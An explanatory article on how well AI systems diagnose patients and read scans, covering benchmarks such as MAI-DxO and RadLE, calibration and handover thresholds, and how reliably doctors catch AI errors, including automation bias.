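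A doctor needs tests that help distinguish between the possible diagnoses. Suppose the smoker's doctor thinks pneumonia and lung cancer are equally likely. One test is positive in 90% of people with pneumonia and 85% of people with lung cancer, so a positive result raises the probability of pneumonia only from 50% to 51%. Another is positive in 80% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people with lung cancer, so a positive result raises it to 89%. (These numbers are invented.) Both might be normal tests to order for a man with a cough, so a system that had only learned which tests usually go with which symptoms could easily pick the less useful one.

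When the doctor should stop investigating depends on how much harm the treatment could do. A few days of antibiotics usually do little harm, so she might prescribe them when she is 80% sure of pneumonia. She would want to be much surer of cancer before sending the patient for surgery.

Studies of how well AI works through a case seem to contradict each other. In April 2026, researchers in Boston reported that LLMs usually fail at differential diagnosis. In October, Microsoft reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as doctors on very hard cases. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers designed and scored their tests.

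### An 80% failure rate on differential diagnosis

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and management, in that order, and received more information as they went.

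Mass General Brigham, which employs most of the researchers, reported two main results in its press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper's wording is slightly more cautious, giving the failure rate for differential diagnosis as "often exceeding 0.80". Marc Succi, the paper's corresponding author, concluded that LLMs are not ready for unsupervised use in clinics and that AI cannot currently replicate this part of the "art of medicine".

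The questions asked for every option that applied, and "failure" here means missing any correct option or including any incorrect one. A doctor who listed one extra disease would also fail. Suppose a question has ten options and a model is right about each one 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Its failure rate is then 80%, even though most of its judgments about the patient are right.

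Other figures in the paper suggest that the models' lists were mostly right. Rao and colleagues also used an accuracy measure that seems to give partial credit, and by that measure the models scored 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. If they scored a little over 90% on final diagnosis, they scored around 70% on the differential.

The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, points the same way. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a five-pointed chart and measured the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible area. That works out as

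PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

where a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in the order they appear around the chart. Grok 4 scored 78%. If its accuracy on differential diagnosis had been only 20%, its score could not have exceeded 68%, even with perfect results in the other four areas. To reach 78% it needed at least 45%.

The models do seem weak at differential diagnosis, which was the worst area for nearly all of them, but the weakness is much smaller than "80% failure" suggests.

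Medical students scored the answers, one student per answer. Their inexperience probably mattered little, because they were comparing answers with a key, not judging the medicine themselves. They did have to match free text to the options, so two students might disagree about whether "chest infection" counts as pneumonia. But each model worked through every case three times, usually with different students scoring, and the results varied little.

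Rao and colleagues also tested the models under less favourable conditions than a hospital might, without web search or optional reasoning modes. Models that their developers had optimized for reasoning still did better, averaging a PrIME-LLM score of 76% compared with 67% for the others.

The test was too easy in another way, because a model that left the true disease off its differential still received the next batch of findings, including results of tests it might never have ordered. In a hospital, doctors may not test for a disease they haven't thought of, so the 90% for final diagnosis probably overstates how well these models would do if they had to run the whole investigation.

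Rao and colleagues think doctors keep several possible diagnoses open while LLMs settle on one too early. Their results can't confirm this difference because they didn't give the test to any doctors.

### Questions designed to mislead

Settling on an answer too early is a particular danger when a case looks familiar. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 multiple-choice questions in which the usual answer is wrong. One is about a patient on a blood thinner, which normally raises concern about bleeding in the brain. This patient has no brain, but GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible. In a question involving an amputated limb, o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

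Fifty-three of the questions included the option to seek more information. These questions test whether someone can tell that it is too early to act, a skill that most medical exams rarely test. For example, GPT-4o overlooked the obvious first step of trying to wake a patient who seems unconscious.

Five doctors averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the models' errors, because a panel of three doctors had kept only questions they thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer. Kim and colleagues attribute the errors to the Einstellung effect, the habit of sticking to a familiar method, which MedEinst was also designed to detect.

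The doctors did better partly because of how the test was designed. Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to exploit a suspected weakness of LLMs, and a set written to exploit human weaknesses, such as poor memory for rare diseases, would probably favour the models. The doctors also got a third of the questions wrong, although they had only two hours, or 72 seconds per question. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on 9 of the 20 questions that most of the doctors missed. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice, and the models date from around the end of 2024. The study is good evidence that a familiar pattern could override a fact those models had learned, but much weaker evidence of how often this would harm a patient.

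Bedi and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in the study where some models' scores fell from 80% to 42%. They replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". A question about the smoker, for example, might have originally listed pneumonia, the correct answer, along with asthma, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. With pneumonia gone, a model can't succeed by recognizing the expected answer and has to rule out the other three.

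If a model scores much lower when the correct option is replaced with "none of the other answers", this suggests that it had relied on recognition. The score could also fall because the model had learned, as a student might, that exam writers seldom make this option correct. Patients don't come with a list of options, so a better test of reasoning would make the model come up with the possibilities itself.

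### How MAI-DxO works through a case

Microsoft's study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated investigations. The researchers also built a system to solve them, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). A later version of the study appeared in Science in October 2026.

Each case starts with two or three sentences. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and dangerously low oxygen. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which it can do only once.

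A separate LLM, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. For instance, it gives results for a complete blood count but not for "blood work", which is too vague. If a requested test result isn't in the file, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. The researchers first had it reply "Not Available", but this revealed that the request was off track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potential problems, and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

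MAI-DxO uses a single LLM to play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be just as informative, and can veto expensive ones that would add little.
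- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis.

Another LLM then scores the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning the core disease is right and treatment would be largely unchanged. In the 2025 version, doctors who graded a sample of the diagnoses mostly agreed with these scores.

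The table shows the Science version's results for the 304 cases, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The costs are estimated US prices for the visits and tests.

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with reference materials | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

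Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that doctors who couldn't look anything up got about 22% of cases right. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

GPT-5 accounts for most of the accuracy. Adding the five-doctor panel raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, or about 13 more cases out of 304. The panel had a larger effect on cost, saving nearly $3,000 per case.

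The New England Journal publishes these cases because they are unusual and instructive, so the doctors' low scores don't mean they misdiagnose most of their patients. The doctors were generalists working alone, and in practice would probably have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison than one doctor.

None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test can't measure false positives. A system that was too quick to suspect rare diseases could do very well on it. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary medicine. The gap there was smaller but still large, at 33 points.

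### The scurvy case

One example in the Science paper is a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to 字母榜, GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disease, ordered test after test, and ended with an explanation that combined several factors but missed the real cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with the patient's gastric bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

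Scurvy results from a severe lack of vitamin C. The body needs this vitamin to make collagen, a protein that strengthens gums and the walls of blood vessels. People who have had a gastric bypass eat less and can absorb fewer nutrients, so they are more likely to become deficient.

GPT-5 almost certainly had this knowledge but seems not to have used it. Scurvy is in every general medical textbook, and GPT-5 got 96% of the questions right on Japan's licensing exam. The panel also adds only instructions to the underlying model, not medical facts, so if the model could recall what scurvy does while playing the five doctors, it could also do so working alone.

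GPT-5 could also have missed the diagnosis because it failed to collect the facts. If it never asked about diet or past surgery, it had fewer facts about the patient to which it could apply its general knowledge of scurvy. Researchers could check by giving GPT-5 all the findings at once. If it then named scurvy, its weakness would be in choosing questions, whereas if it still attributed the symptoms to the nerves, the weakness would be in connecting the answers.

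A similar case in Nori and colleagues' earlier study suggests that asking the right question can matter a great deal. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, investigated whether an antibiotic had poisoned him, ordered a brain MRI and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. In the first round with the panel's instructions, the system considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

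Neither success proves that the system reasoned from a model of the body, since bleeding gums in someone who eats no fruit is one of the best-known patterns in medicine. The researchers also chose these examples to illustrate what the panel does well. An LLM can give different answers on different runs, so GPT-5 might have found the scurvy on another attempt. GPT-5 alone probably also solved some cases that the panel missed.

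If AI models often make errors because they fail to use what they know, an instruction to look for findings that the leading diagnosis doesn't explain can do part of a human expert's job. It can't replace the expert entirely, since MAI-DxO still got about one in six of the hard cases wrong.

### Tests closer to the clinic

Several groups have moved from published cases towards everyday hospital patients. In a study published in *Science* in spring 2026, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview a range of reasoning tasks, some based on the charts of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. According to a summary by the company M3 Global Research, the model included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time across the tasks, outperforming the doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a synopsis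 for clinicians, suggests that such models could be especially useful for second opinions early in a patient's care, when information is limited.

David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, who was not involved in the study, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time" in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). He thinks the open question is how to bring it into clinical work so that it improves care.

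MIRA, an agent developed by Jakob Nikolas Kather's group at Dresden University of Technology and colleagues, correctly diagnosed 88.9% of 574 emergency cases. Like MAI-DxO, it has to gather information as it goes, and another AI agent plays the patient.

In early tests, Google's AMIE produced a list of up to ten possible diseases from a finished write-up, and a separate study rated its conversations for qualities such as empathy. It has since talked to real patients. In October 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston announced the results of a feasibility study in which 98 patients chatted with AMIE from home before their clinic appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history while a doctor supervised each chat live, and the doctor seeing the patient could read the conversation or a summary before the visit. A study like this can show that patients will use such a system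 and that clinics can fit it in, but showing that diagnoses improve would take a larger trial with a comparison group.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Emergency patients will use it directly, and researchers will compare its assessments of who needs care first with doctors' independent assessments. 字母榜 reported in late October that there were no clinical results yet.

### Why the results conflict

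epocrates recommends these models for the early stage of a case, while Rao and colleagues identify that stage as their weak point. The disagreement isn't simply about different models, because Rao and colleagues tested o1, the full version of the model that did so well in the emergency study. The scoring was very different. In the emergency study, an answer could succeed if the true disease or something close to it was on the list. In Rao and colleagues' study, the list had to match the key exactly.

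Both rules have drawbacks. Accepting any list that includes the true disease reflects what matters most for a patient, but a model could improve its chances by listing every possible disease, and someone would have to pay for the tests. Requiring an exact match penalizes padding, but it treats a harmless addition as being as bad as leaving out a fatal disease. A more useful measure would be how often each model left out a disease that was dangerous to miss.

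How doctors and LLMs compare also depends on the choice of cases. Published puzzles test broad knowledge of rare diseases, which LLMs have and no single doctor does. Kim and colleagues' questions need little knowledge and test the ability to notice that something is odd. Doctors and LLMs would probably rank differently on the two.

Models have also improved quickly. Nori and colleagues gave a range of models the same cases and short prompt. GPT-4o got 49.3% right, while o3, which OpenAI released about a year later, got 78.6%. A result for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to what later models can do, and even GPT-5 is now well behind the best models.

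Scaffolding, the instructions and software that organize a model's work, had a smaller effect. In the 2025 study, the five-doctor panel improved accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models. It helped weaker models most, and o3's gain of about 3 points could have been due to chance. If this pattern continues, panels may become less important for accuracy as models improve, though they could still save money on tests.

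The comparison with doctors depends heavily on which resources the doctors could use. In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues barred them from searching the internet because the published cases, with their answers, were online. The 21 doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case and averaged 19.9%. The restriction favoured the LLM, whose training had in effect already covered the reference books. In the Science study, allowing reference materials raised the doctors' score from about 22% to 36%. Consulting specialist colleagues would presumably have raised it further, though probably not for every case, and nobody has measured by how much.

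These differences explain most of the conflict, but not the gap between 83% and 36%. On hard cases presented as text, the best AI systems are very likely better than a generalist working alone. The evidence that they still miss things an alert doctor would notice comes mainly from older models and from questions written to mislead them.

### What a written case leaves out

All the simulated cases depend on someone having examined the patient. When MAI-DxO submits a question about abdominal tenderness, the gatekeeper returns what a doctor found when she pressed on the abdomen, or generates a plausible finding. The system has to identify tenderness as worth checking, but it doesn't have to find the tender spot or judge whether the patient is wincing from pain or from the doctor's cold hands. Michigan Public reports that o1-preview worked only from text, whereas clinicians also have to attend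 to images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

Simulated patients are also unusually cooperative. The gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language and has no reason to hide anything. In the hand sanitizer case, the patient confessed as soon as the system asked. A real patient might be ashamed and deny it, and a doctor might doubt the denial if the patient looked away or seemed frightened. Fear can also be evidence of the cause, since a woman who tenses up when her partner answers for her may have been abused, even if her written history attributes her injuries to a fall.

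Some of these gaps will probably narrow, since AI systems can already process speech and images, but closing others requires a person or a robot in the room. A doctor may therefore still be needed to gather findings even if AI becomes much better at reasoning from them, although a nurse or trained assistant could do some of this work. This reason for keeping a human involved is separate from the claim that a doctor has to catch the system's mistakes.

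The simulations also end with the diagnosis, and many doctors consider choosing a treatment harder. Two patients with the same pneumonia may need different care because one has failing kidneys, lives alone, or would rather not go to hospital, so there is often no single correct answer to score against. Rao and colleagues did include management questions, and the models scored about 8 percentage points lower on them than on the final diagnosis, but higher than on the differential. Because those questions had an answer key, they left out most of what makes choosing a treatment difficult.

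Microsoft also treats diagnosis as only one step. It says it wants to build a system that helps choose treatments, adjusts them as the patient's condition changes, and considers what the patient wants and what care is available. MAI-DxO's scores don't measure any of this. Someone must also be accountable if a treatment decision goes wrong, and a system can be excellent at diagnosis without being able to take that responsibility.

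## Knowing when to hand a case to a doctor

An AI system that gets one case in ten wrong could still handle most cases without a doctor if it handed over the ones it would get wrong. A handover is a system's decision to leave a case to a human instead of answering. Suppose a system misreads 100 of 1,000 scans. If all 100 errors are among the 200 scans where its confidence is lowest, a doctor can read those 200 and the system can handle the other 800 alone. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, handing over 200 scans removes only about 20 errors, and the system still misreads about 80 of the other 800, so its error rate stays at one in ten.

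The argument for a human check assumes that real systems are closer to the second case.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer gains G, a wrong answer costs L, and a handover gains and costs nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the system should answer only when the average result is better than zero:

pG − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to p > L ÷ (L + G)

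If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, L is 9G and the threshold is 90%. If the harm and the good are equal, it is 50%. The threshold should therefore depend on what is at stake. A system should be much surer before it reports that a head CT shows no bleeding than before it names the type of a harmless cyst.

Most tests of AI give a point for a correct answer and take nothing away for a wrong one. L is then zero, so the threshold is zero too, and guessing always gives a better expected score than not answering. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* mentions a widely cited paper arguing that models learn to guess as long as tests reward only accuracy.

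Counting a handover as zero is a simplification, because a handover takes up a doctor's time and helps only if she does better with the case than the system would have.

### What the confidence has to do

The rule depends on the real probability of being right, but a system has only its own estimate of it. If the system is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose instead that it is always 95% confident but right only 70% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, it answers every case, and the average result is 0.7G − 0.3 × 9G, or a loss of 2G per case.

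If the system lowered its confidence to 70% on every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, but every case would fall below the threshold, so it would hand them all to a doctor and save nobody any work. A useful system also needs to have higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The models that Mayer and colleagues tested on unusual anatomy did badly on this, because they rarely chose "Unsure" and did so about as often for the images they usually got wrong as for the others.

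### Radiology's Last Exam, version 1

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each case had one image, one clear diagnosis and no patient history. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The table also includes Gemini 3 Pro, which the same laboratory tested two months later.

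| | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists (average of four) | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, developer interface | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, web interface | 51% |
| Radiology trainees (average of four) | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The laboratory announced the newer result under the title *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). That claim may be wrong, because the original paper's 45% average for trainees doesn't fit their scores by scan type, which are 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, and these average 56%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees. Either way, it was a big improvement on GPT-5.

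Version 1 couldn't test whether a model would hand a case to a doctor, because the prompt asked for one diagnosis and forbade any statement of uncertainty. In a case of appendicitis, GPT-5's reasoning alternated between Crohn's disease and two forms of intussusception (one part of the bowel sliding into another) before settling on one of those two forms. A reader could tell that the answer was shaky only from the reasoning, because the final line gave a single diagnosis, as the prompt required.

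### Version 2: points for admitting ignorance

In July 2026 the laboratory released a second version with 200 cases and tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists. They gave each answer a confidence level from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000, or 10 points per case.

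The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. If every answer had been given at full confidence, the radiologists would have needed about 99 more right answers than wrong ones to reach their score, and Claude Fable 5 would have needed about 76 more right than wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model, nearly matching the radiologists. But it didn't lead the models on the main score, so it must have finished at least 230 points behind the radiologists there. Most of that gap must come from its confidence levels and which cases it answered. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a third measure, the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it hands over the uncertain ones.

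Two invented models show how the scoring can change a ranking. Both give every answer with full confidence. The last column shows the result if a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a right one gained.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score | Score with ninefold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 | −7,000 |
| Cautious model | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% | 700 | −900 |

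The bold model has higher accuracy than the cautious one but a much lower score. With the ninefold penalty, both score below zero, which is what a program would get by always answering "I don't know". The cautious model is right on 82% of the cases it answers, which is good but below the 90% threshold.

### Does the scoring favour cautious readers?

The scoring rule favours systems that decline to answer when unsure more than an ordinary accuracy test does, but it is lenient by medical standards. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so a system raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Few patients would want a system to report on their scan without a doctor at those odds.

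The scoring may also punish a kind of caution that doctors would want. Suppose a radiologist is 60% sure of a diagnosis. At full confidence she stands to win or lose 10 points, so her average gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. If a middling confidence level puts 5 points at stake each way, her average gain is only 1 point. Her best strategy is then to claim full confidence whenever she is more than 50% sure, and being honest about her doubts costs her points. (The Decoder doesn't give the points for the middle levels, so this depends on gains and losses matching there too.)

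Other scoring rules avoid this problem. The Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who is 60% sure gets the smallest average penalty by saying 60%.

The research team found that several of the weaker models would have scored much higher by answering "I don't know" more often, especially open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and models trained for medicine. These models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an extreme example. A small medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered 197 of 200 questions about whether a finding was present, and it said yes every time, although the finding was absent in half the cases.

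Medical training doesn't have to make a model worse, though. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developer's account of a radiology model, credits specialized training for the model's advantage on a set of practice exams for radiologists. No general-purpose model or version of MedGemma passed any of the 70 sheets in one part of those exams.

The Decoder concludes that the models "still lack any sense of their own limits", which goes too far. A model with no such sense would be just as confident when wrong as when right, and would be unlikely to lead a handover index. There is also some evidence that a model's confidence is related to its accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study, published in Radiology in August 2026, in which high model confidence was associated with correct decisions. But an association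 can be far too weak to support a 90% threshold.

Doctors can also be badly calibrated. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that medical professionals reading difficult X-rays were right about 37% of the time while their confidence stayed near 80%. The radiologists' lead in RadLE may therefore be partly due to who was on the panel, or to their knowing that wrong answers would be penalized.

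RadLE's cases are also much harder than those a radiologist sees on a normal day. *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026), a course description from RSNA, the main North American radiology society, makes the general point that rare and difficult cases can reveal how a system fails, while routine cases may better predict how it will perform in a clinic. A model that is overconfident on RadLE could be well calibrated on ordinary chest X-rays. Developers have released stronger models since July, and the laboratory plans to keep adding new ones.

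### Being right once and being right every time

A model's confidence is harder to trust if its answer changes from one attempt to the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test covers very recent models and many of its questions involve images, although it isn't a medical test.

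The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) attributes the best result on this stricter measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

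Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions is presumably lower.

The more worrying result for radiology is that 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. RadLE's first version had found something similar. GPT-5 scored 25% at its low reasoning setting and 26% at its high setting, which took six times as long.

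Software can make use of a model's inconsistency by asking it the same question several times and handing the case to a doctor if the answers differ. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) provides figures for a rough estimate of how well this might work. On a set of school maths problems, the median model got about 94% right. Rewording the problems turned 18% of its right answers wrong at least once, and 64% of its wrong answers right at least once.

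The model gets about 62 out of 1,000 problems wrong. Handing over every problem where rewording changes the result would send about 210 to a human, including 40 of the 62 errors. The model would get about 22 of the remaining 790 wrong, cutting its error rate from 6.2% to 2.8%. About a third of the errors would still get through, because the model gets those problems wrong however they are worded. That share could be higher or lower for scans than for school maths.

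### Training, recalibration and a second model

The simplest way to improve calibration is to correct the model's stated confidence afterwards. Developers collect diagnosed cases that were not used in training, check how often the model is right at each confidence level, and replace the stated confidence with the measured accuracy. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, the software reports 70%. This can work well, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that originally had the same confidence.

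Training can change how often a model declines to answer. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false statements, because the model more often refuses instead of giving a wrong answer. RadLE's handover index also counts how many cases a model answers, so Muse Spark 1.1 could not have won it just by refusing more often. It seems to have been fairly good at choosing which cases to refuse. But Grok 4.5 makes more false statements than its predecessor despite having more knowledge, because it is also more confident in its wrong answers.

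Another option is to have a second model check the first. *RadRef* (2026) presents a method for scoring a written X-ray report against the image without a radiologist's report to compare it with. A separate model estimates the probability that each finding is present, partly from pairs of opposed questions. If its answers to a pair are inconsistent, the estimate moves towards 50%. The finding's contribution to the score is then multiplied by

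g = √|I − ½|

where I is the estimated probability. At 50%, g is zero and the finding doesn't count. At 60% it is 0.32, and at 95% it is 0.67. A hospital could in principle hand over any report with a low score, but *RadRef* is a way of grading reports, and using it for handover would need its own test.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The models that Mayer and colleagues tested almost always mistook fused kidneys for two separate ones, so a second model would nearly always have agreed with the first and made its wrong answer look more reliable. A checker built differently, such as a segmentation tool that outlines the kidneys, might do better.

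A well-calibrated system can lose its calibration when it is used in a new place. Datta's *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat* describes health AI failing in new places as a pattern across institutions and regions. One cause is a change in how common the disease is, since a flag is less likely to be right where fewer people are sick. Software that correctly reports 82% confidence in its flags at a specialist clinic would still report 82% in a screening programme, where only 27% of those flags might be right. Developers can correct for this with Bayes' rule if they know how common the disease is in the new setting. Differences in scanners or patients are harder to correct for.

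A hospital must establish the true diagnosis in a large sample of its own cases, including ones where the system was confident, to find out whether the system's confidence is reliable there. If the hospital checks 300 confident answers and finds no errors, it can be about 95% sure that the error rate for such answers is below 1%. If it checks 30 and finds none, the error rate could still be almost 10%.

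## How well doctors catch AI errors

When an AI system is confident but wrong, nothing signals the error, so a doctor has to find it herself. Her chances of finding it depend partly on how the hospital arranges the check. She may read the AI's draft report and then sign or correct it. She may record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. Or she and the AI may answer separately, and someone then re-examines the cases where they differ and settles them.

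### When a check adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can correct a wrong answer, but she can also overturn a right one. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that she catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

This is lower than e only if ce is greater than f(1 − e).

The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases if c is 70% and f is 3%, which are invented values.

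| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 27 | 57 |
| 3% | 30 | 21 | 29 | 38 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the weaker system's errors but adds to the stronger system's. She corrects as many errors as she introduces when the AI's error rate is f ÷ (c + f), or about 4.1%. The case for review therefore weakens as AI improves, even if reviewers' skill stays the same.

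A small change in f greatly changes the number of errors that remain. If she overturned only 1% of the correct answers, she would cut the stronger system's 30 errors to about 19. How serious the errors are also matters. If the 21 errors she catches are missed cancers and the 29 she adds are unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want her to check.

She can also keep c high if she makes different mistakes from the AI, or has evidence that it lacks, such as the smoker's fever. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) calls this "diagnostic complementarity" and uses it to explain when a radiologist and an AI system can do better together than either alone.

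Doctors and AI often make the same mistakes, though. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Spain conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A computer randomly chose whether to show the AI's suggestions in each consultation. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it still gave a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so they would have missed those errors even without any influence from the software. Doctors who could see the suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance.

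The suggestions still helped overall. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up. Their listed affiliations include the company that makes the software.

### Approving a draft

Doctors seem to catch few errors when they approve AI-written text. In one simulation, researchers gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained false statements or potentially harmful omissions. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives the range as 13 to 15.

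The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unchanged. Some edited a reply but left the error in. All but one sent at least one faulty reply, Medical Economics reports, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

If doctors catch 30% of errors (c) and still overturn 3% of correct answers (f), review only reduces 100 errors in 1,000 cases to 97. A doctor who makes few changes also introduces few errors, so f may be lower than 3%, but 70 errors would remain even if f were zero. The exercise involved messages rather than diagnoses, and the doctors knew that no real patient would read them. But the reviewers who missed "basilar ganglia" in Google's paper had much the same task, because they were also reading finished text that looked right.

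### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

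| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

By these figures, the very experienced radiologists corrected about 46% of the wrong suggestions (c) and departed from about 18% of the right ones (f). If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, as in the 40 test cases, they give the wrong rating about 29% of the time, hardly better than if they accepted every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists are wrong about 38% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion.

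Real screening software is wrong much less than 30% of the time, and the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for anyone. The ratings also depend partly on judgement, so some departures from "right" suggestions may have been harmless. The experiment shows that experience helps but isn't enough. It can't show how often automation bias leads to a missed cancer.

Doctors may be prone to following advice whatever its source. In another experiment that Sánchez covers, researchers told some doctors that a piece of wrong advice came from AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced both groups' accuracy by a similar amount.

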